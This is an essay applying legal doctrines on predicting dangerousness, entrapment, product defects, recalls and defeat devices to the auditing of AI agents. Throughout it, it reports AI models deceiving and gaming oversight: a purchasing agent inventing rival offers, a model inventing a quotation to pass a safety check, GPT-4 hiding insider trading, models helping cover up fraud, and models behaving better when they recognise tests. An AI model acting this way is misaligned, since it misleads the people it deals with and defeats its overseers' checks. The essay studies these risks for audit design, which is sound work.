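About 12% of patients discharged from secure hospitals receive a new conviction for violence within two years. Suppose a tool correctly classifies 70% of the patients who will be convicted and 70% of those who will not. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 84 of the 120 who will be convicted and 264 of the 880 who will not, so only 24% of the patients it flags will be convicted. With a base rate of 1%, that share would fall to about 2%. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* cites a tool that correctly clears 94% of non-offenders, yet only 11% of the people it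 flags offend. The tool's published figures imply a base rate of roughly 1.2%. A low base rate also makes tools look more accurate at identifying low-risk people, because simply declaring all 1,000 patients safe would be correct for 88% of them.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that grades transcripts. Suppose the purchasing agent makes a false statement in 30 of 10,000 negotiations, and the grader catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the honest negotiations. It will flag about 28 negotiations correctly and 100 wrongly. Unless people read the flagged transcripts, the auditors could report more than four times the true rate.

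### Entrapment

Police sometimes arrange an opportunity for a crime and arrest whoever takes it. American law allows this, but the defendant may plead entrapment. According to the US Department of Justice's *Entrapment*, an archived manual for prosecutors, the defence has two elements: the government induced the crime, and the defendant was not predisposed to commit it.

The US Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) concerns where a defendant's predisposition came from. In 1984 Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines with photographs of nude boys, which was then legal. Congress later made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children by post. Over the next two and a half years, two government agencies wrote to Jacobson, posing as five invented organisations and a pen pal. Some of the letters denounced censorship and defended sexual freedom. When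 the agencies finally offered him illegal material, he ordered it. Investigators searched his home, and the only such material they found was the 1984 magazines and what the government had sent.

Five justices overturned Jacobson's conviction. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was disposed to commit the crime before agents first approached him. The majority accepted that he had become predisposed by 1987, but the government could not show that this was independent of the letters it had sent him over 26 months. His legal purchase was weak evidence that he would break the law, because most people obey laws they disagree with. If agents had made him an offer and he had promptly accepted, the entrapment defence would probably have failed.

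Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out in dissent that Jacobson had received two offers of illegal material and accepted both. She thought courts should judge predisposition as of the moment the government first suggests a crime. She warned that under the majority's rule, an official who took a bribe could claim that hearing about the money had given him the idea. Chan Robles' *Entrapment* describes a rival test under which courts ignore predisposition and ask whether the government's methods created a substantial risk that the person tempted would commit a crime.

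Scenarios that tempt a model raise the same problem, because the test may create the conduct that the auditors report. The investigator model in Anthropic's automated audit has far more control over its subject than the postal inspectors had over Jacobson. An investigator might spend 40 messages convincing the purchasing agent that all suppliers cheat and that the factory will close without a discount. If the agent then invents a rival offer, the auditors have learned something about how it acts after reading those messages, but not how often it lies in an ordinary negotiation.

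Unlike the jury in Jacobson's trial, auditors can run the negotiation with ordinary instructions, add one source of pressure at a time, and report how often the agent lies at each step. If it lies in 0.3% of negotiations with no added pressure and 40% of those with all of it, a reader can see how much of the lying the pressure produced. *Jacobson* also suggests caution about indirect evidence. An agent's tendency to bargain hard is weak evidence that it would lie, since most hard bargaining is lawful.

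A successful temptation should have different consequences in an audit than in a prosecution. The entrapment defence protects people from punishment for crimes that officials manufactured. People's responses to pressure can still be informative, and a person who gives in to the same persuasion from a private swindler generally has no entrapment defence. A company needs to know what its AI agent would do after 40 manipulative messages, because some supplier may send them. An auditor can therefore use temptations that would ruin a prosecution, as long as she describes them and does not present the result as the rate under ordinary conditions.

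### Fitness to practise

Licensing bodies judge character without detaining anyone, so their decisions are closer to a decision about releasing a model. A British medical tribunal hearing a complaint first establishes what the doctor did, then asks whether the doctor's fitness to practise is currently impaired. Dame Janet Smith, who led the public inquiry into the murders by the family doctor Harold Shipman, proposed questions that the courts later adopted, including whether the doctor has put patients at unwarranted risk or acted dishonestly in the past, and whether the doctor is liable to do so in the future. A doctor who has understood and corrected a fault may keep working, perhaps under conditions. A tribunal can also suspend a doctor and review the case before the suspension ends.

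American bar authorities, which license lawyers, judge applicants' character before they have practised. They look at criminal records, unpaid debts, cheating at university and lies on the application form, and applicants have to prove their good character. Their discretion has limits. New Mexico refused to let Rudolph Schware take the bar examination because of old arrests, his use of false names and his former membership of the Communist Party. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that events so far in the past did not reasonably show that he was unfit.

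These inquiries may not predict much. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman, in *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015), compared the application files of Connecticut lawyers with their later disciplinary records and found that the files were of little use for predicting misconduct, partly because few lawyers ever face discipline.

The state bears the burden of proof when it wants to detain someone, but an applicant for a licence to practise law has to show that she deserves it. A government that licensed AI models could likewise require developers to show that a model's tendencies are acceptable. The regulator would then not have to prove that the model is dangerous, but developers would need to know what evidence would be enough.

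### Past acts and staged ones

The official purpose of all these decisions is protection, and the person can usually ask for a review. The decisions also nearly always start from something the person did. Addington had threatened and assaulted people, and the Bail Reform Act requires an arrest for a serious crime. The judges in Ilnseher's case said that a past offence is not strictly necessary for detaining someone of unsound mind, but the murder he had committed was central to the evidence against him.

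A model that nobody has used yet has no such history, so the auditors would have to rely on how it behaves in simulations. A past act is partly evidence and partly a reason why it is fair to burden this person and not others like him. Marshall's curfew seems unjust because an unemployed man has done nothing to bring it on himself. A developer has less cause for that complaint if the regulator has tested its particular model instead of relying on statistics about models in general.

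The law already gives staged acts some weight as evidence. In a sting, the seller and the company may both be fictitious, but the majority in *Jacobson* accepted that a person who readily takes up a simple criminal offer shows his predisposition. The inference depends on his believing the offer is real. This is a problem for audits because models often recognise tests.

Aviation regulators also license airline pilots partly on how they perform in flight simulators. The examiner learns whether a pilot can land with a failed engine, but not whether he would drink before a flight, because the pilot knows he is being watched. Airlines use unannounced alcohol tests to detect drinking.

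Simulated acts can therefore take the place of past ones if the model probably believed the situation was real, the temptation was similar to those it will face in use, and the auditors ran enough different scenarios. When a model has probably detected that it is being tested, a few real incidents may be better evidence of what it does unobserved than thousands of simulated ones. In one such incident, Fable 5.1 invented a quotation to get past a safety check.

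### The argument over preventive justice

Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner set out the best-known criticism of these powers in *Preventive Justice* (2014). They accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but object that governments increasingly restrict liberty to prevent harm without the principles and safeguards that limit punishment. In their view, people have a right to be presumed harmless, and the state may override that right only in exceptional cases, normally after a serious offence. Even then, it should use the least restrictive measure that would work, review the case regularly and keep the conditions from becoming punitive.

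Those who defend preventive detention answer that releasing a dangerous person also puts someone at risk. Jean Floud and Warren Young argued in *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981) that the state has to distribute this risk fairly between a known offender and his unknown potential victims. If he has already done grave harm and is likely to do so again, it may be fairer for him to bear the burden. This argument is strongest when the prediction is accurate and the burden is light. A 24% risk is a weak reason to lock someone up for years, but a reasonable one to have a probation officer visit him regularly.

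Much of Ashworth and Zedner's case concerns human liberty, but their demand for the least restrictive measure also applies well to AI models. A regulator who learned that the purchasing agent makes false statements in 0.3% of negotiations should ask whether filtering its outgoing e-mails would be enough before considering a ban. The regulator should also lift any ban if a retrained version passes.

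Regular review matters for approvals too. Doctors can see a hospital patient change, but a company could give an approved agent new tools or instructions without anyone testing it again. An approval should therefore expire when the developer retrains the model or a company substantially changes what the agent can do.

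## When does the law judge what a product or an animal is likely to do?

Courts restrict predictions about people at commitment and bail hearings largely because those people could lose their liberty. An AI model is legally property. Judges and regulators routinely assess the tendencies of property, such as truck wheels and dogs, and a mistake usually costs an owner or manufacturer money. Whether someone must be hurt before the law acts depends mostly on the remedy. Damages require an injury, but an official can usually order a recall or refuse an approval without proving one.

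### Design defects

In most American states, a business that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took every care. In 1998, the American Law Institute, whose "Restatements" of the law many courts follow, sorted defects into three kinds. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a law textbook chapter, reproduces the Institute's definitions. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Under section 2(b), it has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided those risks, and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe".

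A claimant has to prove the right kind of defect. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), Tiburicio Ledesma said his nearly new pickup had lurched out of control because its drive shaft came loose. Ford said the parts had separated when he hit two parked cars and a kerb. The jury awarded Ledesma $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether this truck deviated from Ford's "specifications or planned output". In Texas, a product's failure is not usually enough by itself to prove a defect.

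A bad tendency in a model looks like a design defect, because every copy has the same weights. A claimant's lawyer might still argue that it is a manufacturing defect. If the developer has published a document stating that its model does not lie, the lawyer could argue that every copy departs from the planned output. The claimant would then not have to propose a better design. But the manufacturing category exists mainly for the odd unit that differs from the rest of the production line, and a court might well refuse to apply it to every copy.

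A design defect affects the whole product line, so a court has to judge the design across the product's foreseeable uses. An alternative that would have saved the claimant does not suffice if it would create equal or greater dangers for other users. In *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980), a police officer's car slid sideways into a steel pole, which crushed the passenger compartment. His experts said that a stiffer frame would have kept the pole out. Chrysler replied that a stiffer frame would make other, more common collisions more dangerous. The jury sided with the officer and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict, but the judges worried that the next jury might find a car defective for being too stiff. This can happen because each jury sees the injured person but not the people whom the existing design protected.

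Suppose a filter would stop 90% of the purchasing agent's false statements but delay 2% of its honest negotiations. Over 100,000 negotiations, the filter would prevent about 270 of the expected 300 false statements and delay about 2,000 honest deals. If a false statement costs a supplier $5,000 on average and a delay costs the company $50, the filter would prevent about $1.35 million in losses and cost about $100,000 in delays, plus the expense of running it. An agent without the filter looks defective on these figures.

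The example is only an illustration, because section 1 covers harm to people and property, and the suppliers lose only money. American law is also unsettled on when a model counts as a product, although a new EU directive expressly includes software.

Some courts use an older test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. About half of the states have dropped or restricted this test in favour of weighing risks against benefits, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024). The older test would suit AI models badly. As more people learned that chatbots make things up, a chatbot that did so would count as less defective, even though its behaviour had not changed. The test also fits poorly when an AI agent harms a supplier it is negotiating with, because the supplier is not the agent's consumer.

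Under both tests, a claim begins with an injury, but an injury alone is not enough. Open Casebook points out that products that work exactly as they should can also hurt people.

### Animals with known tendencies

The law on animals is older and comes closer to judging an individual animal's character. Under the American rule, the owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable for physical harm if he knows, or has reason to know, that the animal has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category, and the harm results from that tendency. An owner who knows that his dog bites must pay when it bites a visitor, even if he shut the gate carefully. The rule does not apply if the same dog trips the visitor on the stairs. Owners of wild animals such as tigers are strictly liable even without special knowledge, because everyone knows that such animals are dangerous. Many states also have statutes that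 make dog owners liable for a first bite.

Knowledge matters because most domestic animals are useful and fairly harmless, and it would be harsh to hold every owner liable for harm he had no reason to expect. Once an owner learns that his dog bites, he can muzzle it or give it up, and if he keeps it he has chosen to expose other people to an unusual risk. Because the rule also covers an owner who had "reason to know", he can't escape liability by ignoring the obvious. The evidence is usually the animal's past behaviour. An earlier bite is the clearest proof, but lunging and snapping at people may be enough, so the common name "one-bite rule" is misleading.

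An audit could give the owner of an AI agent this kind of knowledge before the agent first causes harm. But no court appears to have treated an agent as an animal, and it is unclear what category an agent would belong to. If every purchasing agent on the market makes false statements in 0.3% of negotiations, an agent with that rate is normal for its kind. Suppliers would then recover nothing under the American rule, though they would do better if courts treated agents like wild animals.

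English law treats the comparison differently. The Animals Act 1971 covers characteristics that are not normal for the species, and also those that are not normal "except at particular times or in particular circumstances". In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened three horses in a Devon field at night, and they broke out and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car and badly injured the driver. The fences were adequate, so the owners were not negligent. The House of Lords still held them liable, by three votes to two, because horses bolt like that only when something has terrified them, and the owners knew this. The dissenters objected that almost any dangerous thing an ordinary animal does is normal for it in some circumstances, so the majority's reading would make keepers liable for a great deal.

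Under the majority's approach, a company that knew its agent lied only when the budget was tight could not defend itself by showing that all such agents do the same. How often the agent lied in each kind of situation would then matter more than how often it lied overall.

An owner still owes damages for a bite only after the dog has bitten someone, but a court can act against the dog earlier. Under the Dogs Act 1871, English magistrates who find that a dog is dangerous and not under proper control can order its owner to control it, or order its destruction, even if it has injured nobody. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 bans whole types, such as the pit bull terrier, but a court may let an owner keep a banned dog if satisfied that this particular dog is not a danger to the public. The court considers the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether the owner is suitable. Experts who have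 tested the dog's reactions often give evidence. An owner who is allowed to keep the dog must have it neutered, insure it, and keep it muzzled and on a lead in public.

This is probably the closest existing law comes to a verdict on an AI agent. The court judges what one individual tends to do, relies partly on staged encounters, considers who will be in charge of it, and can permit it subject to restraints.

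### Recalls without an injury

American vehicle law also allows a finding of defect without an injured claimant. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*. A federal statute of 1966 required manufacturers to notify owners of safety-related defects, and Congress later made them pay for the repairs. General Motors (GM) had sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a three-piece wheel that sometimes broke without warning. The government began to investigate in 1968, after the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader reported an accident that had injured someone, but it did not need to prove that accident or any other. It collected sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 broken wheels, and a statistician estimated that the total would have been 1,503 if every owner who had reported a failure had given a statement.

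GM blamed the owners, many of whom had overloaded their trucks with large campers. It argued that only failures within its stated load limits should count. The trial judge had held that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause. The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions and held that a part is defective if it is subject to "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes abuse the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen, but failures from ordinary ageing and wear do not count.

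A number of failures is "significant" if it is more than trivial. The judges said that this depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and how important the part is to safety. They had no doubt that the estimated 1,503 failures among 810,000 wheels, about 0.19%, were significant. They would presumably have tolerated a much higher rate for a part such as a radio, whose failure seldom endangers anyone.

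Once the government shows a significant number of failures in a part that should last as long as the vehicle, the court presumes that they occurred in ordinary use. The manufacturer then has to prove that gross, unforeseeable abuse caused them. Loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds would be unforeseeable. But GM could foresee some overloading, because it had fixed a plate to each truck giving a maximum of 7,500 pounds, when the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. The case went back for trial because a few owners admitted to very heavy loads, one of them 9,700 pounds. The government can still lose despite the presumption, as it did in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), where a federal trial court applied the same test to a complaint about cars whose rear wheels locked during braking.

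Under this standard, a developer could not rely on terms of use that forbid manipulation. If the developer knows that some suppliers will try to manipulate a purchasing agent, those attempts are part of the agent's normal operation, and the agent needs a margin of safety for them. The D.C. Circuit also observed that failures of a part in police cars might not reveal a defect in the same part in family cars, because the police drive so differently. An audit of an agent that buys steel may likewise be weak evidence of how the same agent would behave when buying medicines.

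The evidence in *Wheels* came from vehicles on the road, but the statute also let the government find a defect through testing or research. Manufacturers also had to notify owners of a vehicle that did not meet a federal safety standard, even if it had never failed in use.

### Approval before sale

Aircraft regulators cannot wait for a significant number of failures. The approval rules sort failures by how bad their results would be, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1*, calls for a lower likelihood for worse results. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". The Code of Federal Regulations (*14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, 2024) describes this as a failure that nobody expects to happen in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of the type. Engineers take this to mean a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

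That figure has a fairly rough origin. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them due to faults in the aircraft's systems, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different failures capable of causing a catastrophe, and divided the allowance equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

No manufacturer can demonstrate this by flying, because by the rule of three it would take about three billion hours without the failure, or one aircraft in the air for some 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This result depends heavily on the systems being independent. If just 1% of the failures have a cause that disables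 all three at once, the rate rises to about one in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times the limit. The rules therefore add requirements that do not depend on a probability. For wiring, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1709* forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

This method works poorly for software, because software does not wear out and the same input can trigger the same error in every copy. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave one specification to 27 programmers who worked separately, then ran their programs on a million test cases. Multiple programs failed on the same test case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Aviation regulators require a stricter development process for software that could do more damage, and generally do not ask for the probability of a software error. A company that adds a second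 AI model to check its purchasing agent's e-mails should expect the two models' failures to be correlated too, especially if both models come from one developer and had similar training.

An approval is also unreliable if it rests on wrong assumptions about people. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 with a control function that could push the nose down on a signal from one sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly, but two crashes killed 346 people.

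Drug regulators accept far more harm than aviation regulators do, because a drug's benefits can outweigh serious side effects. In the United States, a company must show by well-controlled trials that its drug works, and that the benefits justify the risks for the patients who will take it. A trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one in 5,000, so regulators continue to collect reports of side effects after approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a longer trial showed more heart attacks and strokes among people who took it for over 18 months. Drug trials have an advantage over most approval tests because researchers observe the drug's effects in real patients. Auditors of AI models could similarly release a model to a small group of customers first and monitor it closely.

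### Better conduct under test

All these approvals assume that whatever is tested will behave much the same way afterwards. Volkswagen deliberately broke that assumption. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars with emissions equipment on board and found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the American limit, although the model had passed its laboratory test. As Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Loses Top EU Court Case in Diesel Scandal* recounts, the US Environmental Protection Agency then found software that rigged the tests. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

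The European laboratory test followed a fixed pattern of speeds. According to *Un constructeur ne peut installer un dispositif d’invalidation* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its ruling in case C-693/18, the software recognised this pattern and opened a valve that sent more exhaust gas back into the engine, which reduced emissions. In ordinary driving, the software partly shut this system down. An expert told the French investigators that leaving the system on would have greatly reduced pollution but clogged the engine faster, making maintenance more frequent and expensive.

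EU law prohibits "defeat devices", which are design elements that sense driving conditions and adjust the emission controls so that they work less well in normal use. The judges held that software counts as a design element. It was no defence that the controls occasionally worked fully on the road, when the driving happened to resemble the test. The exception for protecting the engine applied only where there was an immediate risk of damage that would endanger people while the car was being driven, so preventing clogging and ageing did not qualify. Prosecutors did not have to show that the fumes had made anyone ill, because the device itself was unlawful.

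A second ruling covered software that did not need to recognise a test. Volkswagen had replaced the original program with one that kept emissions within the limits only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C. The German authority had approved this update, but the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022) reports that the judges found this "temperature window" to be a defeat device too, since temperatures below 15 °C are normal in Europe. Buyers could in principle cancel their purchases. The judges did not regard the defect as minor, even if the buyer would have bought the car knowing about the device.

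The two rulings correspond to two problems with audits. A developer would be doing what Volkswagen first did if it wrote a program that detected a regulator's test scenarios and switched to a more cautious model. Training that improves a model's conduct only in situations similar to the test is more like the temperature window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example, since it behaved well in almost all blackmail tests but worse in unfamiliar situations, although nothing suggests that Anthropic intended this.

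The rule is hard to apply unchanged to AI models because it depends on intention. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, and it would be odd to say that a pattern in its weights exists "in order to" mislead the regulator. A law for AI models could leave out purpose and prohibit any gap between how a model behaves when it recognises a test and how it behaves otherwise. In the earlier example, the agent made false statements in 0.1% of the negotiations it recognised as tests and 1.1% of the rest. A regulator could refuse approval because of this difference without accusing anyone of cheating, and reserve fines for developers who created the gap or hid it. Inspectors caught Volkswagen's cars by testing them on the road, but the gap in an agent's behaviour would be difficult to measure because auditors can seldom be sure which simulations it has recognised as tests.

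| Regime | Tendency judged | Main evidence | Must someone be hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Avoidable danger across foreseeable uses | Comparison with an alternative design | Yes, for damages |
| Owner's liability for an animal | Danger abnormal for its kind | Past behaviour the owner knew of | Yes |
| Order to control a dog | Danger to the public | Past behaviour and expert assessment | No |
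| Vehicle recall | Significant number of failures in normal operation | Failures on the road, or tests | No |
| Aircraft approval | Catastrophic failure | Analysis of parts, and tests | No |
| Drug approval | Benefits and risks for patients | Controlled trials | No |
| Defeat-device ban | Weaker emission controls outside the test | Examination of software, road tests | No |

### Where a model is unlike a wheel

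Most of these regimes deal with physical failure, while alignment auditors often look for deception or disobedience, and this affects what evidence is available. A truck owner notices when his wheel breaks and can report it. A supplier who believes an agent's lie about a rival offer doesn't know there is anything to report, so an agent that lies well will produce fewer complaints than one that lies badly. A regulator who waited for a significant number of reported failures might therefore take longest to act against the most deceptive agent. This is a good reason to rely on tests and on inspection of the company's own records.

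Auditors also have to decide what counts as a failure. Engineers usually agree that a wheel broke, though they may dispute why. But if an AI purchasing agent writes that it "cannot go higher than $40" when its instructions allow $45, some people would call this a lie and others would call it ordinary bargaining. Auditors can't calculate the agent's failure rate until someone settles that question. Emissions limits were easier to enforce because they specified a unit of measurement.

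The law could still treat some lying as a malfunction rather than a person's wrong, as Ramakrishnan (2026) proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He would let a jury hear a negligence claim against the developer, without further proof of carelessness, if a model behaves much as a person would in committing a crime or an intentional tort. He would also extend the developer's duty of care to economic and emotional injuries from such behaviour. The supplier who lost $20,000 to an invented offer would benefit from both changes. The proposal uses the law about people to define the bad behaviour and a rule borrowed from products liability to determine what the victim has to prove. Courts would have to adopt it, and the Texas judges in *Ledesma* would probably have been wary of it.

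### A human substitute or a dangerous tool

Boeglin describes a similar choice for AI, which the law could treat either as a substitute for the person who used to do the job or as a dangerous but useful tool. As a substitute, the system would owe its user duties such as loyalty and obedience, and ethical questions would be left largely to the user. As a dangerous tool, it would have to give strong weight to society's interests, and public rules would restrict it to protect other people.

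An auditor who saw the purchasing agent as a human substitute would test for what a company expects of a good buyer, such as whether the agent stays within its budget, understands what the company wants, and keeps its highest price secret. She would also look for conflicts of interest, such as a preference for suppliers that use the same developer's software. An auditor who saw the agent as a dangerous tool would start with the suppliers. She would count the agent's false statements to them and test whether it refuses when a manager tells it to lie. She would also compare its results with those of other agents and safer designs, and ask whether a filter or an off switch works.

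The first approach still gives suppliers some protection, because the law of deceit binds human buyers too. In Boeglin's example, an assistant that books hotels may not blackmail the hotelier for a cheaper room, even if its user would not mind. But the two approaches emphasize different failures. An agent that lies whenever its owner asks badly fails the second audit, though under the first it has at least been obedient.

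Boeglin says the choice is not binary and suggests that advanced assistants could be "artificial fiduciaries", which would owe loyalty to their users and also obey public rules. An audit based on this idea needs separate scores for loyalty to users and honesty towards outsiders, because improving one may worsen the other. For example, retraining the agent to be generally more forthcoming might reduce the share of negotiations in which it makes false statements from 0.3% to 0.1%. If the agent then also began to tell suppliers the highest price the company would pay, a single combined score might not show that it had become a worse negotiator for the company.

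## Can a legal rule be turned into a test of a model's tendencies?

An auditor who wants to score the purchasing agent's honesty towards suppliers needs a definition of a dishonest act. She could write her own or use the one in the law of misrepresentation, which courts have refined over centuries of disputes between buyers and sellers. Turning the legal definition into a test takes several steps, and the law helps much more with some than with others.

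### Building AI to follow the law

The idea began as a proposal for building AI agents that included testing them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that in high-stakes settings, above all in government, developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for demand them. They call an agent that would obey anyway an "AI henchman". They base their proposal on the ordinary law of agency, under which employees have to obey only lawful instructions. They answer the objection that software is a tool and tools have no duties by arguing that if a knife could detect that its user was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

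Researchers have been testing models against particular laws for several years. In a 2024 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulated firm. It often traded on an insider's tip and then hid the reason from its manager. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated chief executive told models to help cover up fraud and violence. In ten runs each, Google's Gemini 2.5 complied eight times, Gemini 3 Pro nine times, Kimi K2 Thinking five times and GLM 4.7 every time. These models are no longer the newest, and ten runs of one scenario are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

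Kolt and colleagues use "legal alignment" for the broader project of designing AI systems to operate according to legal rules, principles and methods. They distinguish tests of legal skill, such as bar exams, from tests of whether a system obeys the law while doing another task. They regard law as only a minimum standard because it does not address many important moral questions. They also warn that law can be too strict a standard, since courts excuse some violations, such as those committed out of necessity, and some acts of civil disobedience have been admirable.

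In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents but doubts that developers can make agents reliably fulfil them. A model might learn to appear law-abiding during tests and behave differently once oversight weakens, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". This worry is serious, but it applies to every kind of alignment audit.

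Hernandez Delgado also raises an objection specific to law. If developers train a model on the letter of a rule, it may look for technically lawful ways around it. For example, a purchasing agent that has learned never to state a falsehood might write that "several other firms make this part" to lead the supplier to infer that one of them has made an offer. If developers instead train the model on the rule's spirit, it has to reason about purposes and values, which brings back the disagreements that legal rules were supposed to settle.

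Courts have the same difficulty with half-truths and manage it by deciding cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) describes how a rule's meaning becomes more specific as judges apply it to varied facts. An auditor can likewise give graders a set of decided cases along with the text of the rule. Some transcripts will still be hard to grade, but probably far fewer than if the graders had only the word "honest".

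### Choosing the rule and fixing the facts

The auditor has to decide which country's law to use, which area of law, and how to interpret it. For the purchasing agent, deceit is a poor fit because nobody in a simulation relies on a false statement or suffers a loss from it. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a minor crime in the Model Penal Code that suits a simulation better. The crime is making a "false or misleading written statement for the purpose of obtaining property", and the prosecution need not prove that anyone believed the statement. The word "misleading" also covers the half-truth about other firms.

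Next, the auditor has to build scenarios that settle every fact the rule depends on. For example, if the purchasing agent's files list all the offers the company has received, any other offer the agent mentions is false.

Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) took particular care over this step in *Copyright-Bench*. They had AI agents choose pictures for a commercial website, for merchandise or for a presentation to investors. The agents could choose from 200 photographs, half in the public domain and half under copyright. The two halves looked alike, and an agent could tell them apart only by reading the copyright notice in a file's hidden data. Every task could be completed with public-domain pictures alone, so no agent needed to use a protected one. Hui and colleagues also excluded situations in which "fair use", the main American defence to copying, was plausible.

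A scenario should not make the legal issue too obvious. Hernandez Delgado cites a study in which most of eight models refused more than 90% of 322 requests to help violate the laws of war. Those requests were openly illegal, but an agent looking for a picture or a cheaper valve seldom gets such a clear signal.

The agent also needs a real opportunity to break the rule. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break European Union law while carrying out harmless requests. In its worst category, only about 30% of the runs used the tool the test depended on, and the researchers had to discard the rest. The purchasing agent's auditor should decide in advance how to count a negotiation that ends after one message, because counting it as honest lowers the measured rate of dishonesty.

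The auditor then treats the agent as if it were a person doing the same job. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) defends this by arguing that an agent's conduct either complies with the law or violates it, whether or not anyone can be held liable. But the auditor still has to specify what kind of person. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities as the agent. Matching the information seems fair, since a human buyer remembers last week's phone calls and can ask a colleague, while the agent has only its instructions and files. But also matching the abilities is too generous, because it would excuse a weak model for mistakes that a competent buyer would not make. English negligence law makes no such allowance for learner drivers, who are expected to drive as carefully as qualified ones.

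### The mental element

Like deceit, the Model Penal Code's offence requires the speaker to know that the statement is false or to be reckless about whether it is true. Legal scholars disagree about how to apply such requirements to a model.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose largely doing without any inquiry into the model's state of mind. They think the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and should hold the people who build and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care. In their view, the best justification for examining what a person actually thought is that it protects human freedom. For example, people might avoid lawful speech if an innocent mistake could make them liable. They argue that this justification doesn't apply to today's AI programs,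 which have no such freedom to protect.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, keep the concept of intent but treat it as a legal tool. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system chose its own methods
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
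- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

Responsibility would stay with the humans behind the system. To study persistence, researchers asked an agent to build a small web server with a login system and sabotaged its working environment with missing software, blocked files and similar faults. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal.

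Two transcripts show how these approaches differ. In one, the purchasing agent reads files that contain no rival offer, then invents one. In the other, it cites a real offer that expired in March, because it overlooked the date. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a grader would count the invented offer, but would count the expired one only if a reasonable buyer would have noticed the date.

Gervais and Nay's factors hardly distinguish the two transcripts. Reliance, difficulty of explanation and setting are the same in every transcript of the audit, and the other two factors concern how the agent pursued a low price, not what it knew about the offer. The factors are meant to help courts decide whether to treat a system's conduct as intentional, and they seem more useful for that than for grading e-mails. The factor about explanation makes sense in court, because a company should not escape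 liability just because nobody understands its system. In grading, however, it would make a poorly understood model look more deceitful than a well-understood one that wrote the same e-mails.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest more specific kinds of evidence. They propose treating an agent as "knowing" any information someone has put into it, but this rule is too crude because it would count the overlooked date as a knowing lie. They also suggest looking at the agent's written reasoning, which is better evidence of guilt than of innocence.

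They also suggest that a grader could drop the mental element for many purposes. The grader could record a "deceptive business practice*", with the asterisk distinguishing it from the human crime, whenever an agent made the false statement in circumstances where a reasonable person would have expected the harmful result. They argue that public policy should focus more on whether agents make harmful false statements than on whether they are morally culpable.

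The auditor can use more than one of these approaches. She could report that the agent made 30 false statements, of which, say, 24 were inventions and 6 were oversights. She can also test the agent's purpose, as no court can, by rerunning the negotiations with a supplier whose price is fixed and telling the agent that it is fixed. If the inventions disappear and the oversights do not, the agent was probably inventing offers to get a lower price.

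### One transcript, element by element

Suppose an AI agent is buying 5,000 valves from a simulated supplier, which asks $52 each. The agent's files contain no other quote. The agent notes in its reasoning that a competing price would help, then tells the supplier that another firm has offered the same valve for $48. The supplier matches that price. A grader applying the law of deceit would find the following.

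| Element of deceit | Evidence in the transcript | How the grader knows |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | The e-mail mentions an offer that is not in the files | Observed |
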